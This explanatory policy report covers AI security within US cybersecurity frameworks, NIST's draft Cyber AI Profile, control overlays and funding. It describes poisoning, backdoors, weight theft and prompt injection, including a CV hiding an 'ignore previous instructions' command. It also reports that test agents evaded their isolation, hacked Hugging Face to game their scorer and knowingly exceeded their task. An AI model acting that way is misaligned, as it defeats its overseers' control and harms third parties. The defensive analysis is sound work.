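# Integrating AI security requirements into national cybersecurity frameworks and funding

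## What AI security requirements are and how policy can link them to cybersecurity

An AI security requirement is a rule or recommendation for protecting an AI system, its data, its model weights or its agents from attack or misuse. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to produce its output. An agent is a system in which a model acts through software tools (sending email, running code, approving a payment) instead of only producing text. Governments built most of their cybersecurity frameworks, purchasing rules and grant programmes before such systems were widely used. They now have to decide whether to add AI to these existing arrangements or set up separate ones.

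In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise organisations to address AI security within the cybersecurity frameworks they already use. A cybersecurity framework is a published structure of security outcomes or measures for managing cyber risk. The agencies argue that an AI system is an IT system and faces many of the same threats as any other, because it runs on software and hardware and exchanges data over networks. They also acknowledge that the tools and standards for securing agents are immature, and that governance designed for people does not always suit software that acts by itself.

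Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) emphasize that second point more in *AI Security Priorities*. After consulting more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, they conclude that older security practice cannot fully address the new threats on its own. The two positions are compatible. What has to be added to older practice depends on which part of the system an attacker targets.

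### What there is to protect

The training data shapes how the model behaves. Training produces the weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. When the model runs, it takes in the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, and often documents or web pages that the surrounding software fetches. An agent also has permission to use certain accounts, files and tools. All of this depends on chips, servers, networks and software libraries, which security teams have been defending for decades.

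*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attackers by what they control: some of the training data, the model itself, the documents the model will read, or only the ability to query the model. It also notes that different organisations often collect the data, train the model and build the application. A rule that binds only one of them therefore leaves some assets uncovered. A hospital that buys a chatbot, for example, can restrict the chatbot's permissions but had no say over its training data.

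### The main attacks, and how far ordinary security reaches

Data poisoning means inserting chosen material into the data a model learns from. Developers scrape text from a vast number of websites, so attackers have many places to insert it. For instance, some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. According to Vassilev and colleagues, poisoning a relatively small share of the data may be enough to plant a trigger phrase that switches off a model's refusals, or to make a coding assistant suggest insecure code.

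Ordinary security practice partly addresses this by having the publisher post a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that anyone who downloads the data can check it against. This catches a swap made after publication but not poison that was already in the data when the publisher computed the hash, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that finding poisoned samples in a large body of text may be very difficult. Similarly, scanning a downloaded model file for vulnerabilities manages some risks but does not reveal a backdoor trained into the weights. Researchers have shown that such backdoors can survive further training, including safety training. One fallback is to treat the model as an untrusted component and limit the harm its output can do.

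Prompt injection is an attack that puts hostile instructions into the text a model reads while in use. The user can type them (direct injection), or a third party can hide them in something the model will process (indirect injection). David C gives an example of the indirect form in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one applicant's CV contains hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview.

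SQL injection is a similar problem in web development, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database executes it. Developers can prevent this with a "parameterised query", which sends the command and the user's input separately so that the database never treats the input as a command. Vassilev and colleagues compare the two problems because in both cases data and instructions arrive mixed together. David C accepts the resemblance but thinks it is dangerous, because it leads security staff to expect the same kind of fix. A language model only predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, and nothing inside it separates instructions from data. Training and filters can lower the attack's success rate, but blocking known phrases is a weak defence because an attacker can reword the attack endlessly.

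He advises assuming that an attacker will sometimes fool the model and restricting what it can then do. A model that reads email from strangers, for example, should have no more access than those strangers would get. If the remaining risk is too high, the task may be a bad use for a language model. For the same reason, a supplier cannot honestly promise, and an auditor cannot confirm, that a system meets a requirement to prevent prompt injection, but they can do so for a requirement that limits its actions, such as being unable to send money whatever it reads.

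Weight theft looks more familiar, because weights are files, and companies know how to encrypt files, restrict who can open them and log each access. But encrypting stored weights does not protect them while the model is running. Two of the ten most important priorities in the ranking by Gekker and colleagues address this: hardware enclaves that shield weights during operation, and purpose-built tamper-resistant modules to hold them. A company also cannot recall stolen weights the way it can cancel a stolen password, and a thief can retrain the model to remove its refusals. Attackers can also extract information more slowly by sending a model carefully designed queries. Researchers have recovered part of the internal structure of commercial models this way, although that is far from copying a whole model.

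States are the thieves of most concern, and the top-ranked priority in the same list is a national strategy to deter them from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. RAND, a US research institute, grades protection for model weights by the attackers it can withstand, up to the best-resourced states. Several of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services, and outside reviewers checked the recommendations with that in mind. The ranking is best read as informed opinion from a small group.

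The last attack, misuse of an agent's access, requires no theft. The six agencies describe a hypothetical company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent relies on and uses it to make the agent alter contracts and approve payments. The logs record these actions as a trusted agent's normal work. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with few rights manipulates a program with many. In another of the agencies' examples, an employee asks a patching agent to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. Because the agent has the necessary permissions, it deletes the logs and the evidence in them.

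Much of the security that AI agents need is standard cybersecurity. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list prerequisites in an appendix, and nearly all are familiar practices, such as limiting each role to the access it needs, using credentials that expire when the job is done, and rehearsing incident plans. But these measures do not address the risk that a cleverly worded request could lead an agent to use a legitimate permission for an illegitimate purpose. The agencies therefore also call for checking permissions at each request and requiring human approval before high-impact actions. They advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which is hard to reconcile with their opening remark that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

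### When the AI system is the intruder

In all of these attacks, someone outside the system wants to harm it or use it for their own ends. But in July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability with fewer safeguards than it applies to its public products. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that no human directed them to break in.

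*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, and one at Redwood Research, is the fullest outside account. It found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had worked out how to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received impossible tasks. They were looking for a way to trick the automated scorer, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They recognised that this was outside their assignment and went ahead. By OpenAI's account, the attack was also pointless, because the scorer never made the check they were trying to defeat.

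The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July while the company's assessment was still under way, reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models.

Ordinary security covers a fair amount of this case. The agents used exposed credentials and software flaws, as human intruders do, and OpenAI's response included conventional steps like stronger isolation, less internet access and tighter control of model weights. But an earlier response based on ordinary security had not been enough. On 5 July, after agent activity had knocked out an internal service, OpenAI's security team opened an incident, closed a known hole, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. An internal team had noticed agents leaving messages in late May, but the people leading the July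 response did not grasp what that meant, and testing resumed with the agents working on the rebuilt service.

Wijk and colleagues had access to about 1,300 transcripts, so they are a good source on what the agents did and why. They did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and OpenAI could redact non-public information, so the evidence on whether better controls would have stopped the attack comes mostly from the company itself. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers doubt that better security controls alone will prevent a repeat as agents grow more capable. OpenAI likewise wants more work on alignment, meaning getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend. A security requirement cannot align a model, but it can at least require a developer to treat its own model as a possible attacker, which few rules written with outside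 attackers in mind would do.

### Securing AI and AI for cyber defence

In the Hugging Face case, the defenders also used AI. A language model that sifted security alerts helped the company notice the break-in, and AI agents then worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the analysis. It then switched to an openly available model on its own machines.

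AI for cyber defence means using AI to find flaws, detect intrusions or respond to attacks on any computer system. Securing AI means protecting the AI systems themselves. Policies often put both under one heading. Gekker and colleagues place secure code generation, which would improve software of every kind, in the same top ten as hardware for guarding model weights. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), by the US Congress's audit body, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), is mainly about how attackers and defenders use AI. In one of its cases, a low-skilled attacker used commercial AI services to break into devices that had weak passwords and no second login step. Those victims needed better passwords, and protecting AI systems would not have helped them.

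Using AI for cybersecurity overlaps with securing AI, because attackers can target the AI tools that protect a network. GAO notes that generative AI can widen the attack surface, and two of its 16 policy options would serve both purposes: a risk-based approach to buying AI products and research on identity management for agents. But the distinction still matters, most of all for funding. An agency could spend its whole budget line for "AI and cybersecurity" on tools that scan for intruders and leave its own chatbot vulnerable to hostile emails.

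### How a government can attach a requirement

Governments can put AI security advice into practice through four main channels. First, they can add it to a cybersecurity framework, either in the main text or in a profile, which is a version that sets priorities for one technology, such as NIST's profile for AI. Frameworks reach many organizations but are usually voluntary. Second, they can make it a condition of government contracts, which binds only suppliers. Third, they can use grants and budgets to pay for the work directly or attach conditions to money that others receive. Fourth, they can issue directives to their own agencies. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can issue binding operational directives, which civilian federal agencies must follow but private companies need not. Governments can also combine these channels, for example by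 using a contract to require a supplier to follow an otherwise voluntary framework.

The budget channel needs care in the United States because Congress authorises programmes and funds them separately. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Appropriations Process*, authorisation bills establish, continue or modify agencies and programmes, and appropriations then fund them. An authorisation often contains a figure that is easy to mistake for funding, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Budget Process* describes that figure only as guidance on how much to provide. Discretionary programmes get their money through 12 appropriation acts.

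Suppose a law authorised $50 million for training in AI security. The programme would exist in law, but Congress could later give it $50 million, $5 million or nothing. Congress also sometimes funds an activity that it never separately authorised, so a missing authorisation doesn't prove that a programme has no money. The Congressional Research Service's *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* cites GAO's view that such an appropriation in effect carries its own authorisation.

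### Four questions to ask of any link

Announcements about AI and cybersecurity tend to sound alike, whether they concern a draft for comment or an enforceable rule. Four questions separate them.

1. Does AI security appear in the text by name? A general duty to protect computer systems arguably covers AI already, but an organisation can meet it without ever thinking about poisoned data or an agent's permissions.
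2. Is the text final? Agencies revise drafts and bills often die, so a supplier has little reason to spend money on either.
3. Is it binding, and on whom? An order to federal agencies and a condition on contractors are both binding, and they reach different people.
4. Is money attached? For American programmes that means an appropriation, or existing funds that the agency may lawfully use for the purpose.

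Whether a document covers AI security, whether it is binding, and whether it comes with funding are separate questions. The NIST catalogue of attacks is entirely about AI security and has been final since March 2025, but Vassilev and colleagues state in a footnote that it is voluntary and does not have the force of law. It also provides no funding. If an agency wrote it into its contracts, suppliers would have to follow it, but they would still have to find the money to do so.

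## Extending the NIST Cybersecurity Framework to AI

The main American attempt to add AI to an existing cybersecurity framework is a draft profile that NIST published in December 2025. It builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, released in February 2024, which lists the results a security programme should achieve. The profile is meant to show organisations with a security programme what changes when they buy AI, build it, or face attackers who use it.

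### How the framework works

The framework has six functions. Govern covers strategy, policy and responsibilities. Identify covers knowing what the organisation has and what threatens it. Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover cover the stages from preventing an attack to repairing the damage. The functions divide into 22 categories and then into 106 subcategories, each a single outcome with its own code. For example, PR.AA-01, under Protect, is that the organisation manages the identities and credentials of its authorised users, services and hardware. Each organisation chooses how to do this. A small firm might use a password manager and a list of accounts, while a bank might need a whole department.

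Few organisations can work on 106 outcomes at once, so they use profiles to decide where to start. An organisation can write its own profile by recording which outcomes it achieves now and which it wants to achieve, and it can then plan work to close the gap. A "community profile" serves the same purpose for a group with a shared problem. NIST has produced them for sectors including manufacturing, finance and telecommunications.

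The framework is voluntary for private companies, although a contract or a regulator can make it compulsory for some. But Executive Order 13800, which President Trump signed in May 2017, directs federal agency heads to manage their cybersecurity risk with the framework or its successor. The order does not mention profiles for particular technologies, so the AI profile would be optional even for agencies without a further instruction.

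### What the draft profile adds

NIST published the draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (NIST IR 8596) on 16 December 2025 and accepted comments for 45 days. It was written by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues at NIST and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. The profile deliberately does not define AI. Its examples include large language models and agents, but also search engines, recommendation systems and expert systems built on human-written rules. Leaving AI undefined should keep the profile from going out of date quickly, but it means much of the advice has to be general enough to fit both a chatbot and a program that balances load on a power grid.

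The draft has three focus areas:

- **Secure** is about protecting AI systems, including their data, supply chains and the other systems they rely on.
- **Defend** is about using AI for cyber defence, such as sorting security alerts, and about the risks of relying on it.
- **Thwart** is about resisting attackers who use AI, for instance to write convincing phishing emails, disguise malware or run several stages of a break-in with agents.

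Securing AI therefore has its own column, where an organisation can find what it has to do to secure its own chatbot.

Each of the 106 outcomes has a row in the draft's tables. One column holds general considerations, and each focus area has its own column with a proposed priority, sample considerations and references. The Defend column can also list opportunities for AI to help achieve the outcome. Priority 1 ("high") marks the outcomes to address first as resources allow, and priority 2 ("moderate") marks those to address next. Priority 3 is "foundational", which Megas and colleagues say does not mean low. They describe the ranking as subjective, based on observation and expert judgement, and expect organisations to adjust it.

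Where the draft has nothing specific to AI, the entry is "standard cybersecurity practices apply". That phrase was one of the most disputed parts of the draft.

The profile itself gives few methods, so it includes references to help readers find them. The general column cites security controls in NIST's catalogue SP 800-53, which NIST is separately adapting for AI through "control overlays". The focus-area columns cite AI-specific sources, including the catalogue of attacks by Vassilev and colleagues, MITRE's ATLAS database, guidance from the non-profit OWASP, the EU cybersecurity agency's threat report and a security framework from the data and AI software company Databricks. However, many Thwart entries have only a note that references are pending, and NIST's own AI Risk Management Framework is missing from the list because NIST was revising it.

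### Three outcomes in detail

The table below shows how the draft treats three outcomes. The PR.AA-01 row comes from NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), slides for a public meeting in April, and the other two rows come from the draft. The number in each cell is the proposed priority.

| Outcome | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR.AA-01: manage identities and credentials | 1. AI systems may need their own accounts, and their actions must be traceable | 2. AI can flag unusual logins; defensive agents need traceable identities | 1. Standard practices apply, but AI makes it easier to gain access to credentials |
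| GV.OC-05: know what the organisation depends on | 1. Identify which business outcomes rely on AI; teach users its limits | 2. Identify which defences rely on AI; add human checks and confidence thresholds | 3. Standard practices apply |
| GV.OC-03: understand and manage legal duties | 3. The law on privacy, copyright and AI training is changing | 1. AI can summarise rules and spot non-compliance; defensive tools must respect privacy duties | 3. Standard practices apply |

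Under PR.AA-01, a company with a purchasing agent would give the agent its own account instead of letting it use an employee's. If the agent later altered a contract, the logs would record the change under the agent's account, but not whether an attacker had manipulated the agent. A separate identity therefore helps more with investigating an attack and cutting off the agent's access than with preventing the manipulation.

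The Thwart entry for the same outcome has the highest priority even though it adds no new measures, because the priority number reflects urgency rather than novelty. AI makes it easier to obtain other people's credentials, so organisations should quickly put in place the protections they ought to have had anyway.

GV.OC-05 covers dependencies. Hugging Face discovered during its July 2026 investigation that it depended on commercial models, when they refused to help. A company that had listed which of its defences relied on AI, and tested what happened when the AI was unavailable, would have been more likely to discover such a dependency beforehand. The draft also recommends thresholds for when an AI tool's output is reliable enough to act on.

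The priorities for GV.OC-03 are harder to justify. Understanding legal duties is a top priority when using AI for defence, but only a third-level priority when securing AI. This may be because the Defend column mixes risks with opportunities, and AI is useful for compliance work. NIST later acknowledged that readers could not tell whether a Defend priority reflected the considerations, the opportunities or both.

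The entries also vary in how easy they are to check. An auditor can find out whether an agent has its own account. For GV.RM-02, on risk tolerance, the advice under Secure and Defend is to include AI-specific risks in the organisation's formal statements and update them regularly, but an organisation could do that and still run a badly protected model.

### What commenters wanted

NIST held a workshop on the draft in January 2026, on the 14th, and received more than 1,400 comments there and during the comment period. In its workshop summary, NIST reports broad support for the profile. Participants asked for more on agents, worked examples, advice on testing and a format they could filter. They also wanted clearer thinking about who is accountable when AI security fails.

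Some of these requests are in tension. Participants wanted resources detailed enough for smaller or overwhelmed organisations to implement, but also asked NIST to avoid guidelines so specific that they would soon be obsolete.

Two industry groups run by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy also supported the profile and asked for changes. The Cybersecurity Coalition wanted NIST to explain how its frameworks fit together and to address agents that interact with each other without human involvement. The Hacking Policy Council wanted a clear line between security flaws and other AI problems such as bias, because organisations find, fix and disclose them differently. It also recommended bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws), more AI red teaming (simulated attacks), and protection for researchers who test systems in good faith. Many of its members do AI security testing, so they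 stand to gain from this advice, but the distinction between security flaws and bias is still useful.

### What NIST proposed to change

NIST took the main disputes to three online working sessions in April and May 2026, and circulated its preferred answers beforehand.

The biggest proposed change was to remove the priority levels. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the first session reports that commenters found the levels unclear and wanted to know how NIST had assigned them. It argues that hospitals, shops and power companies have different priorities, that rankings would quickly become outdated, and that they could conflict with those in other profiles. NIST was also worried that, because organisations use profiles to justify budget requests, a security manager could have trouble getting funds for something NIST had placed at the lowest level.

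These are good reasons to distrust the numbers, especially as NIST had published no method for assigning them. But dropping them would leave 106 outcomes with notes and no suggested starting point, which is hardest on the small organisations that workshop participants were concerned about. The budget argument also supports keeping the numbers, since a manager could have used a "1" to get money. As one alternative, NIST considered a four-level scheme with a new level for work to do before anything else. A short list of such work might have kept most of the numbers' benefit.

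NIST also proposed replacing "standard cybersecurity practices apply" with "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified". NIST and some commenters disagree about how much of AI security ordinary practices cover. NIST's example is that encrypting model weights is no different from encrypting other stored data. The commenters replied that language models bring risks beyond standard controls, including prompt attacks and the theft of weights. Both are partly right, since NIST's example applies only to stored weights.

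NIST considered a definition that included a reminder for organisations to apply their normal safeguards to AI components, the connections between those components and other systems, and the channels through which they act. It preferred a version stating that the existing security programme is sufficient. The reminder seems better, because a company may have excellent access controls but never have applied them to its new agent.

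NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the second session considers putting advice on agents in a separate section, throughout the profile, or only in selected outcomes. NIST preferred the last option because it thought a separate section would be harder to use and advice throughout the profile would give one technology too much weight. It favoured the same approach for "zero trust", the principle that no user, device, model or agent should be trusted by default and that each request needs checking.

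The essay's possible additions are much more concrete than most of the December draft. They include short-lived credentials, records of every tool an agent uses, strong checks before sensitive actions, and a kill switch. They also include monitoring for agents that unexpectedly gain privileges, and response plans for "unintended autonomous actions". These last two would apply to the case of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, which happened about two months after NIST wrote the list.

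NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the third session is about who should do what. NIST preferred to name developers, deployers, managers and end users in the considerations, so that each outcome has someone responsible for it. But it recognised that organisations divide work in many ways and that fixed roles could make the profile rigid.

Commenters disagreed more sharply about an "AI bill of materials". A software bill of materials lists the components in a product, and the AI version would add details such as the model's version, its training data sources and a fingerprint of its weights. Supporters thought it would help with audits, while opponents said the standards and tools were immature. NIST preferred to add it to existing software bills of materials and publish a minimum set of fields, although it conceded this might distract from the profile's main purpose. Such a list would help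 a buyer discover that a model came from a suspect source, but it would not show whether the training data had been poisoned.

NIST also plans to publish an Excel workbook alongside the final PDF. A company could filter the workbook to show only the Secure column or load the outcomes into its own compliance software.

### Status and the change of name

None of these changes has reached a new draft. NIST had planned to release an "initial public draft", the next formal stage, during 2026. A copy of NIST's project page, *Cyber AI Profile*, saved on 14 November still showed the status "Reviewing Comments" and linked only to the December 2025 text. NIST published summaries of its two workshops in August, including *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (2026), by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues. NIST's roadmap includes another workshop and possibly a second public draft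 before the final version, so a final profile before 2027 is unrealistic.

The work is moving more slowly than participants had hoped. MeriTalk reported that Katerina Megas, the first listed author, said stakeholders had asked NIST not to go quiet for months between holding a workshop and releasing a draft. She hoped for meetings every few weeks or every month, but the project page lists none after 12 May 2026.

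The "SI" in the new name stands for "Super Intelligence". On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to use that term in official communications (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The order covers documents other than statutes (Mills, 2026, *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*). NIST's page now refers to "Generative SI", but the draft keeps its original title, so anyone looking for it may need to search under both names. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found in December that some other agencies still said "AI".

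The new name does not change the profile's recommendations. A legal definition could matter more, and the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft one, as Stanciuc reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026). "Superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. If Congress adopted a similar definition, a law that used the term could exclude the ordinary chatbots and fraud detectors that NIST's draft covers.

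### Is a voluntary profile enough?

The best argument for the profile is that many security teams already know the framework. They can add AI to their existing risk registers and audits without learning a second system. Stakeholders repeatedly told NIST that they did not want something new just for AI. NIST can also issue a profile without a vote in Congress and revise it when the technology changes.

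But the draft assumes that organisations already have a security programme, and familiarity helps only those that do. The process has also been slow, even though it avoids Congress. NIST published its concept paper in February 2025 and had not issued the initial public draft 21 months later. Meanwhile, companies have been giving agents access to their email and finance systems.

A voluntary framework can acquire legal weight. In 2018 Ohio passed a law that gives companies a defence against some data-breach lawsuits if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. The law lists NIST's framework but not the AI profile. A company sued over an attack on its chatbot could still cite a final profile as evidence that it had taken reasonable care, and the plaintiffs could cite it to show what the company had ignored. Some commenters warned NIST that readers might take "standard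 cybersecurity practices" to create expectations on top of those that regulators already impose.

This route to influence is slow and uncertain, though, and it probably works best on companies with lawyers, insurers and something to lose. It does little to sway a developer that decides the protection costs too much. The profile is explicitly about AI, but it is still a draft, is not binding and provides no funding. A school district that followed the advice on PR.AA-01 would still have to find the money for software and staff to manage its agents' accounts, although the profile might help its security manager argue for a larger budget.

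## Turning AI threats into specific security controls

The Cyber AI Profile lists outcomes, such as an agent having its own identity, and lets each organisation decide how to achieve them. An auditor needs something more specific to check. In the US government, this is a control, a single security measure such as restricting who can read a file. NIST has published a catalogue of controls since 2005, and since 2025 it has been working out which of them matter most for AI systems and how to adjust them.

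### The control catalogue

The current edition is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually called SP 800-53. Each control has a code with two letters for its family and a number. AC-02, for example, is the access-control measure on managing accounts. Each entry has a statement of what the organisation must do and a discussion that explains it. Many also have "enhancements", extra measures with a second number in brackets. Some statements contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. AC-02 requires regular reviews of accounts but leaves the interval blank, and an AT&T worksheet for assessors (2018) sets it at a year or less.

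SaltyCloud's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5* explains that Congress and the White House require federal agencies to use the catalogue. NIST itself cannot order anyone to use it. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, which updated a 2002 law, requires every agency to have an information security programme. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) directs agencies in Circular A-130 to follow NIST's risk management process when they choose controls. Each agency's inspector general audits the result every year. Private organisations can use the catalogue voluntarily. It does not apply to national security systems unless the officials responsible for them approve it.

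Each agency applies only some of the controls. It rates each system as low, moderate or high impact, according to how much harm a breach would do, and starts from the matching "baseline", a standard selection of controls in a companion document, SP 800-53B. An agency's chatbot is an information system, so these rules already cover it, but the agency lacks an explanation of what the controls mean for a chatbot. For instance, CM-02 requires a record of a system's approved configuration, and it is not obvious what that record should contain when the system includes a model that changes with each round of training.

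### How an overlay adapts it

An overlay is a set of controls chosen and adjusted for one kind of system, and any group with a shared problem can write one. According to *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025), slides for a NIST webinar, an overlay can add controls to a baseline, modify or remove them, or fill in values they leave blank.

Pillitteri and Vassilev propose a four-step method in which an organisation identifies how it uses AI, assesses the risks of those uses, selects and adjusts controls for those risks, and compares them with the controls it already has. Their slides list 13 threats to generative AI. As an example, they match one of these, model poisoning, to 11 controls, including least privilege, malware protection, integrity checks and supply chain measures. An organisation is most likely to learn something from the last step,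 because a control can be in place across the company without covering its AI components. For example, a company might scan email attachments for malicious code but not the model files its engineers download.

NIST states in the project's FAQ that organisations "are not required to use the provided overlays". A federal agency must still apply its baseline controls to an AI system, but it can ignore NIST's advice on how to do so unless OMB or another authority says otherwise.

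### NIST's overlay project

The control overlays project grew out of feedback at a workshop on the Cyber AI Profile, according to NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* (2025). NIST released the concept paper on 14 August 2025 (NIST, 2025). Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025) reports that the paper describes risks to AI as distinct from those to traditional software, particularly in model integrity, training data and misuse. But NIST expected to manage these risks largely with familiar controls.

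The concept paper proposed five use cases, which NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes. NIST later arranged them into four volumes, to follow a general volume on method:

| Planned volume | Use case | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| IR 8605A | Predictive AI | Models that forecast or classify, for example to screen CVs or assess credit |
| IR 8605B | Generative AI | Assistants that create text or other content, including summaries for staff |
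| IR 8605C | AI developers | Controls matched to NIST's existing advice on secure development and preventing misuse |
| IR 8605D | Single agents and multi-agent systems | Software that plans and acts with limited human supervision |

NIST aimed to publish the first draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. Instead, NIST (2026) circulated an annotated outline of the predictive AI volume in January, for discussion at the same workshop as the profile. It then planned to release full drafts of the general and predictive volumes by the third fiscal quarter, which ended on 30 June, and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources.

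That deadline passed without a draft. On 20 October 2026 NIST changed the project's name from COSAiS to COSIS to comply with the president's order on "super intelligence". A copy of the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, saved on 2 December still offered only the concept paper and the January outline. (The "SI" in control codes such as SI-10 is older and stands for System and Information Integrity.)

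The order of the volumes is also a problem, because agents come last even though they can do the most damage with a misused permission. Predictive AI is still a sensible place to practise, since organisations have used it for longer and its inputs are usually easier to constrain.

The list of attacks used to build the overlays is changing. NIST's method matches each attack in the 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues to controls that could address it. On 9 November 2026, Vassilev and colleagues released a draft successor, with comments due by 18 December. NIST (2026) says the new edition focuses on attacks on agentic systems and indexes them separately. This should help with the agent volume, but NIST will also have to check its existing matches.

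### A worked example: protecting training data

The January outline covers two workflows. In one, a model screens job applicants' CVs. In the other, a model uses sensor readings to predict which equipment parts will fail and creates work orders. Staff then update the model using records of the maintenance that was needed. Suppose a federal agency uses the maintenance model for its vehicles.

The asset is the training data, which consists of sensor readings and repair records. The threat is data poisoning. An attacker who gains access to the repair records deletes the entries for brake failures, and after the next update the model no longer warns of them.

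The existing control is AC-06, least privilege, which the moderate baseline already includes. As worded in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, it limits users, and processes acting for them, to the access they need for their assigned tasks. The agency might apply it carefully to its mechanics but overlook the training pipeline, the software that automatically collects data and retrains the model.

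NIST leaves the least-privilege requirement unchanged for AI, but adds to its discussion that least privilege should extend to services, models, pipelines and AI agents. Organisations should consider giving separate identities to the training pipeline, the service that runs the model and any monitoring agent, and each service account should have access only to specific datasets, model files and computing resources. In the vehicle example, only the workshop's own software could add repair records. The training pipeline could read those records but not edit them, and the prediction service could read the finished model but not the training data.

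An auditor then has to decide whether the agency has really done this. NIST (2022) publishes assessment procedures for the catalogue as SP 800-53A. They use three methods, which *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems* lists as examine, interview and test. AT&T's worksheet gives an idea of the detail involved. For AC-02, an assessor examines lists of active accounts, disabled accounts and people who recently left, along with records of each account's last login, and interviews the staff responsible. Good evidence for the vehicle model would include:

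- a list of every human and machine account that can reach the repair records, with an owner and a reason for each
- the actual permission settings, exported from the storage system
- logs of which accounts have changed the records
- a test in which the assessor tries to edit a record from the pipeline's account and fails.

The agency would have to check that the pipeline follows least privilege, not just require it in a policy document. Some of this checking could be automatic, since NIST (2016) describes software tests that compare a system's desired state with its actual state. The agency could run such a test every night and learn by morning if someone had given the pipeline permission to edit.

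Even so, AC-06 would not stop a dishonest mechanic who is authorised to enter repairs, or someone who tampers with a sensor. Other controls have to cover those cases. Under SA-15(01), on quality metrics, NIST expects organisations not to deploy a model that misses the metrics they have set. If the agency tested each new version on a fixed set of past brake failures, it would probably notice that the model had stopped predicting them.

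### How much the outline changes

The outline discusses 11 controls and lists 48 more as candidates. All 11 come from the existing catalogue, but six are not in the moderate baseline, so an organisation that has met the baseline would still have new work to do.

The adjustments are also mild, since NIST expands the discussion of all 11 controls without changing their requirements. It fills in a blank for only one, RA-05 on vulnerability scanning, where it recommends a scan when the system is deployed, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals based on risk. The overlay is less useful to auditors as a result, because the discussion explains a control but is not a requirement. If the vehicle agency ran its pipeline and prediction service from one account, an assessor could not point to a rule that forbids it and would have to argue from the original text that one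 of the two had more access than it needed.

NIST's draft adjustment for protecting models is more ambitious. It extends SC-07(10), a control on preventing exfiltration that normally concerns data leaving a network, to information that an attacker collects by querying a deployed model. That information might reveal how the model works or what was in its training data. No file leaves the network in such an attack, and each query may look innocent. An auditor can confirm that the organisation monitors queries and tests for leaks, but will find it much harder to judge whether the monitoring is good enough. The outline gives no threshold for suspicious use.

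NIST also assumes that an organisation has a working security programme and has implemented the whole moderate baseline. This keeps the overlay short and suits federal agencies, which have to apply a baseline anyway. A small company that wanted to secure one AI tool would find most of the controls it needs in another document. NIST has asked for alternatives to this assumption.

### Prompt injection: a threat that controls can only limit

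NIST has not yet published an overlay for generative AI, but the candidate controls in the January outline indicate how such an overlay could address prompt injection. Suppose an agency has an assistant that reads emails from the public and summarises them for staff. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions. The table lists four controls the agency could use and illustrates what each would achieve.

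| Control | What an auditor could confirm | What the attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| SI-10, input validation | A filter is running and catches a set of known attacks | Reword the instructions until they pass |
| AC-06, least privilege | The assistant's account cannot send email or open personnel files | Distort the summary that staff read |
| SI-15, output filtering | Software removes links and blocks identity numbers | Insert a false claim in ordinary words |
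| AU-02, event logging | Logs record each email, summary and action | Succeed, and leave a trail for investigators |

Least privilege is the most useful of these because it still limits what the model can do after an injection succeeds. An auditor can only report how the filters performed against the attacks in the test. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues covers direct and indirect injection. According to the OECD, which lists it in a database of AI policies, the taxonomy describes each mitigation and assesses its limitations. Cisco, which sells AI security products and employs one of the taxonomy's authors, says only that measures such as input filtering and a second model acting as moderator "help minimize risk".

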